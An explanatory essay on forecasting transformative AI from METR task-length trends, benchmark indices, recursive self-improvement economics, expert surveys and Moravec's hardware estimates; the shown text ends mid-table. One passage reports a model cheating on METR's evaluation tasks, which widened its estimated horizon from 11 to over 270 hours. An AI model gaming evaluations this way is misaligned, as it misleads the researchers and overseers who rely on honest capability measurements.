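Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as the time skilled people need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR tests finished models, so its measurements include gains from better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Forecasters who use this trend don't have to guess what a model with a given loss could do.

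### Timing people and testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One 56-minute task requires inferring from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program that does it. An eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a tool for testing trading strategies.

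The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and set each task's length to the geometric mean of their successful times. For 21 tasks without such timings, researchers estimated the length. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

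Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

METR (2026) updated the estimates in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the results. The last two rows of the table include that correction. They come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The other rows show the January figures.

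| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR put it at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Most later accounts give a pace close to the 131-day figure, which is a little over four months.

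The estimated doubling time for task length also depends on which tasks are used. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the old set and shorter on the new one, even though most of the tasks and models were the same. The new tasks lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. METR's staff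 judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar trend with a different method. They inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, without using human times. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time, and the line explained 81% of the variation. They used it to convert results from other benchmarks into human time, and found a doubling time of about six months. This supports METR's result but isn't fully independent evidence, because the conversion relies on METR's timings.

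### Does falling loss explain the trend?

The formula for all-or-nothing scoring also gives a simple model of how loss and task length could be connected. If one mistake ruins a task, an AI that gets each of n steps right with probability p has a success rate of pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

With p = 0.99, the horizon is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but the AI could do tasks ten times as long.

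The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his version, an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which he calls its half-life. The 50% horizon equals one half-life.

If ℓ is the AI's loss on the choice it makes at each step, the horizon is 0.69/ℓ steps, so halving ℓ doubles the horizon. If ℓ falls in proportion to the reducible loss on general text, each doubling of the horizon would require 49 to 90 times as much effective compute, depending on which of the two versions of the 2022 scaling law is used. That would take 17 to 20 months if effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

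Task horizons have doubled every four to seven months, but at the assumed growth rate, effective compute grows only about 2.5- to 5-fold in that time. On these assumptions, falling loss on general text explains between a fifth and two fifths of the doublings. The rest must have come from the mistakes that ruin tasks becoming rarer much faster than average loss fell, or from models getting better at recovering from them.

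Some direct evidence suggests that newer models recover better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 sampled failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The constant-error model leaves out recovery because it treats every mistake as fatal.

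The model also gets the shape of the success curve wrong. It implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, regardless of how reliable the AI is. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

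A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of almost five, even though its error rate is constant on each kind of task.

Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern in 26 AI systems. In that study, 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts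 were independent and the usual success curves were right.

A longer horizon may therefore mean that an AI can do more kinds of task, and not that it makes fewer random errors on each. This matters for transformative AI because a research programme might include steps at which an AI fails every time. The constant-error model would then overestimate the AI's chance of finishing the programme.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how ten models progressed on 71 research and engineering tasks that let an AI keep improving its answer for hours. Models with similar early scores often finished with very different ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. Average scores kept rising, but the share of models still improving on a task fell by 35 percentage points between the first and last intervals of an attempt.

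The team condensed the models' results on 29 other benchmarks into five factors and used these to predict the scores. Their predictions of later scores were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 3.1 points when assuming that scores would stop rising. The study doesn't test pretraining loss as a predictor. But if starting level and later improvement depend on different abilities, no single number, whether loss or an error rate per step, can fully describe how well an AI will do on long tasks.

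### From 16 hours to a work year

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must choose a starting horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If the starting horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and the required horizon is a work year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. The table gives the wait in months.

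| Doubling time | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) | Three work years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 | 34 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 | 60 |

A model would reach a one-year horizon in September 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in June 2030 if it doubles every seven. Requiring a three-year horizon instead adds 6 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cut his requirement from three years to one. Nobody has tested an AI on tasks of either length, so no measurement could have settled the choice.

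Extrapolating task length gives a date that is much less sensitive to the threshold than the Direct Approach's. Requiring tasks ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months. In the Direct Approach, with the original constants, requiring ten times as much text adds more than five years, even if effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated that halving o1's 39-minute horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. They had little doubt about the past trend, and attributed most of the uncertainty to possible changes in that trend and to how well the tasks represent real work. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster pace of 2024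 and 2025 continued.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, extends METR's trends to the same work month and work year, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Its error bands come from resampling the models and, as the study notes, don't cover uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The study describes its dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

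### Few long tasks

Time horizons are hardest to measure for the latest models. METR's January 2026 task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not set a tight upper limit on its time horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

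Kwa and colleagues reply that if the set contains unusually easy tasks, every model's measured horizon will be too long, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. They are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon. But the slope could still be wrong if the long tasks are mismeasured in a different way from the short ones.

The team ran into that problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The horizon there seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. The labels had probably understated how long the easiest repairs take. Four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes when the team timed people doing them. Correcting such labels would raise the horizons of the weaker models and flatten the trend.

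Cheating by models makes task-length estimates more uncertain. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The gap is at least 4.6 doublings, or at least 18 months of progress at the faster pace and 32 months at the slower one.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard to achieve. In METR's data, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential so far, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of human time on longer tasks, and the curve could flatten or steepen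 again. The seven doublings needed to reach a work year are in this longer range, where difficulty hasn't been measured.

### Software tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR largely accepts the first criticism. Its tasks have automatic scoring and clear instructions and involve no other people.

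Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by giving tasks a point for each of 16 "messy" features they had, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner half, so messiness lowered success rates without slowing their improvement. This evidence doesn't extend to research, because no task scored above 8 and the team thought writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15.

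The horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure task length. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems' success rates were consistent with task lengths based on the contractors' times. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace experienced staff therefore has to add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 29 months. METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

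METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the growth rates differ too. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI has much shorter horizons on the companies' actual work. In OpenAI's data, the 80% success horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend. The OpenAI trend covers only four months, but it measures work closer to the kind that matters for forecasting transformative AI.

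A 50% success rate is also too low for much of this work. METR replies that the choice of success rate hardly changes the trend, because in the 2025 data the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. But a higher success rate means starting from a shorter horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes is almost 11 doublings short of a work year, compared with just over 7 for its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% therefore adds 13 months at the faster pace and 24 at the slower one.

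Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold, though the error ranges are wide enough for the difference to be noise.

### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast based on METR's trend accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend and gave a median of August 2027 with one forecaster's inputs.

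The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the model in June 2025, and the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They disagreed mainly about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. The original model gave this a 45% probability, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months, seven doublings would then take 21 months instead of 28.

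If the first doubling of the horizon takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, where d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into T / (1 − d) months. With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal noticed that today's horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the model gives the same date whether current AI can do 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds.

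The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time, because they think the horizon becomes easier to double as AI becomes more capable. This removes the absurd result, but it makes the forecast depend on knowing where current models are on the curve.

They defend faster-than-exponential growth with an argument that Kwa and colleagues also make. An AI that can do everything human experts can, at the required success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition, because no task is too long for it. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is to exist, though the argument doesn't show when. The response concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, and one of its authors guesses that the departure from exponential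 growth will become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR's current tasks are too short to test this.

titotal also showed that many different curves fit the past data, and the forecasters agreed. They had made outright errors as well. Fixing one mistake in the code that titotal had found moved the median date by about nine months. With all the corrections from titotal, another critic and the forecasters themselves, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

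titotal argues that nobody should base major decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters answer that people have to plan around some expectation about AI anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. This is a reasonable case for building such models. But a median that moves by more than two years after a round of corrections is weak grounds for preferring 2027 to 2029.

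### A trend in calendar time

Unlike a reducible loss of 0.017 nats, a time horizon of "a month of programming" describes work that an employer might pay for. This makes it much easier to infer a model's abilities from its time horizon than from its loss, at least for software.

A forecaster who replaces loss with task length gives up the scaling law, which researchers can test by predicting a larger model's loss before training it. METR's trend line plots task length against release date, and each new model tests it once. The line has no term for compute, data or training methods, so it can't be used to explain a change in pace.

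A related forecast failed quickly. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the tasks were nearly too easy for the model, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

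The trend could also slow down. Kwa and colleagues expect compute limits to slow it somewhat, and AI that helps with AI research to speed it up. The AI Futures Project allows for such changes by treating the horizon as a function of effective compute instead of time. If effective compute has been growing by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year while the horizon doubled every four months, each doubling has taken 0.4 orders of magnitude. If growth fell to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, as the superforecasters' inputs imply, a doubling would take 16 months, and a one-year horizon would be more than nine years away instead of 28 months.

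## From test results to transformation

Loss, benchmark scores and task length can all be measured. To get a date from any of them, a forecaster has to decide what value would be enough to transform the economy or science, and nobody has found a way to measure that threshold.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast, because models first score near zero on it and a few years later near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

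score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. Software then fits C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each.

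The scores determine only the differences between capabilities. Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave each predicted score unchanged, so Ho and colleagues arbitrarily set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, to zero. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. They admit that these numbers mean little by themselves. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with different units.

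According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for each factor of ten. Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would therefore produce roughly the recent pace, and Genewein and colleagues give tenfold as their conservative estimate of that growth.

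No score on the index marks transformative AI, so forecasters have to judge for themselves how much more progress it would take. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Such a jump takes about 18 months at the pace they measured after April 2024, which was 0.69 index units a year. At that pace, a forecaster who thinks two more jumps would be enough would expect transformative AI in about three years, and one who thinks it will take five would expect it in about seven and a half.

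Capability scores also predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), so a capability forecast can be converted into a time horizon. Extending a slower long-run trend of 0.55 units a year gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A horizon in weeks is easier to picture than a capability score of 4.4, but the forecaster still has to choose the task length that would be transformative.

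### Two tests that fell quickly

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections are unlikely to explain much of such a large rise.

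ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that manages its context in a way OpenAI designed, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

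Rises like these don't require a sudden acceleration. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 8 in the formula above. A model whose capability is 0.4 below the benchmark's difficulty scores 4%, and one 0.4 above it scores 96%. Frontier models improve by 0.69 units a year, so they go from the lower score to the higher one in 14 months. Ho and colleagues had also warned that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of the newest tests, because almost every model was still on the flat part of the curve.

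Anyone who took the 5% score in 2025 as a sign that research-level mathematics was decades away was badly wrong. But anyone who chose a near-perfect Tier 4 score as the threshold for transformative AI must now explain why the economy looks much as it did before. The economic effects may be delayed, since companies need time to put a new model to use.

### What has changed outside the tests

AI adoption is growing, but much more slowly than test scores. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. This share doesn't measure how much of the firms' work AI does.

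Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives about AI's effects on their firms. Nine in ten reported no impact on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years, whereas one definition of transformative AI requires world output to grow by 15% in a single year. For most of those previous three years, models were much weaker than they are now, so the answers about the past are better evidence about delays in AI's economic effects than about what current models could eventually do.

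One would expect AI to have its largest effects in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the job. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise releases by 30%. Making coding instantaneous would raise them by only 56%, until AI took over some of the other tasks too.

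The AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), says that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a doubtful measure of progress, since a model can write many more lines than a task needs.

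In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models as raters and estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's report of the announcement adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

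The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents* describes an outside test run by METR. The test used a public project in which contributors had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4% at that rate, but they made only small contributions. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which may be where they are least useful.

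### Two routes to transformation

Forecasters mostly assume that AI would transform the world either by doing a large share of all work or by automating AI research, which would then produce much better AI.

Genewein and colleagues describe a version of the first route that needs no new abilities. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few organisations can now afford would become available to nearly everyone. But the tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks, as with software releases, and much of the useful work might require newer and more expensive models. On this route the date depends heavily on how quickly firms reorganise, and a loss curve gives no information about that.

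The second route could be faster, because it starts inside a few companies that already use their own models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better AI speeds up research and higher output funds more of it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough, but the speed of that spread is the hardest part to forecast. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so it can't predict when that will happen.

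### Does the research loop sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the first effect wins, so that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their model, the condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model one point higher on the Epoch index. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when algorithms become more efficient by a factor of e.

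They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and u has to exceed 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at that stage if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

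Nobody has measured u directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made researchers four times as productive over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. They took the fourfold figure from a survey of Anthropic staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and they consider it very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, which would be only 2–4% a point.

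On these numbers, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the 15% threshold is also very uncertain. The table varies the two growth rates used to calculate r and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The last column gives the total gain in research productivity that would have been needed over the 16 points.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Threshold per index point | Gain needed over 16 points |
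|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% | 37-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | 3.2-fold |

Epoch AI's review of the evidence gives tenfold progress in algorithms as its best guess, and with that figure the reported fourfold gain would already be enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. That growth may well have sped up recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

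The value of u is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff.

But research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

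An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before, and the gains would end there.

The acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI may become very good at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as optimising code, without getting much better at other work in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover methods that help with everything else. A forecaster who dates transformative AI from automated AI research is assuming that the gains will spread in this way.

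### Same data, different years

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panelists' median probability for this was 80%. Multiplying the medians, which is only approximate, gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

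The definition also requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets this standard.

The same experts expect large effects sooner than that. Asked how much AI will matter by 2040, they gave, on average, a 24% chance that it will matter about as much as agriculture did and an 11% chance that it will matter more, for a total of 35%. That question is closer to the usual meaning of transformative AI.

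Forecasts for the late 2020s tend to concern narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's corrected median of November 2029 was for a superhuman coder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor. Neither milestone requires AI to outperform lawyers or teachers, so either could be reached on time without contradicting the panel.

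Some of the disagreement is about the trends themselves. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, and at METR's doubling times of four to seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours six to ten months later. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 was only 3.4 hours, so the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress.

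Yet correcting this would not bring the panel's dates close to 2029. Superforecasters expect AI to do the eight-hour tasks in 2028 and AGI to arrive in 2047, nineteen years later. Going from eight hours to a work year takes eight more doublings, or three to five years on METR's trend. The other fourteen years or more must come from superforecasters expecting the trend to slow, or doubting that an AI able to do a year of programming could also do everyone else's job.

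Early and late forecasts differ mainly over the second possibility. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of two people who know the evidence well. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031 for AGI. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla scaling law, has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks to measure progress towards human-level AI. Two forecasters could thus predict the same scores for next year and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

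Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Many are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

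Short-term results haven't settled the matter. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores of 2025 slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

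## How Moravec, Kurzweil and the biological anchors model dated human-level AI

Before there were loss curves to extrapolate, forecasters dated human-level AI from the price of computers. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, then predicted the year in which an affordable computer would match it, a point known as hardware parity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model also used the brain for comparison, but it estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI.

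### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it, a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

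10⁶ patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) had used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

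Moravec's estimate would have been much lower if he had scaled up from the retina by neuron count instead of volume. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio puts the brain at 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions a second, although Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He conceded that the retina is not typical of the brain and said he would use another part if he had a convincing program to compare it with.

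Moravec also supported his estimate of the brain's computing power with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to match Deep Blue. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because if it had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

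### Reading a year off the price curve

Moravec argued that a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only if it cost less than a person, for example if its computer cost $1,000. In 1998, individual AI programs ran at about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions a second required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs would reach the required speed in 2033 at the first rate, 2024 at the second or 2016 at the third. Moravec predicted that home computers would be fast enough before 2030.

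Moravec's earlier forecasts depended on heavy government spending. In 1974 he thought the brain performed about 10¹² operations a second, and that an Apollo-scale effort could wire together enough chips to match it in ten years for a few billion dollars. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might equal people by the next decade. Nobody funded the project. *Mind Children* then predicted that $10 million supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Ten years later, he had raised the requirement tenfold but kept almost the same date, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

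These are dates for hardware, and he expected human-level machines later. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, gives a schedule:

| Period | Robots |
|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow fixed programs, with about the brainpower of a reptile |
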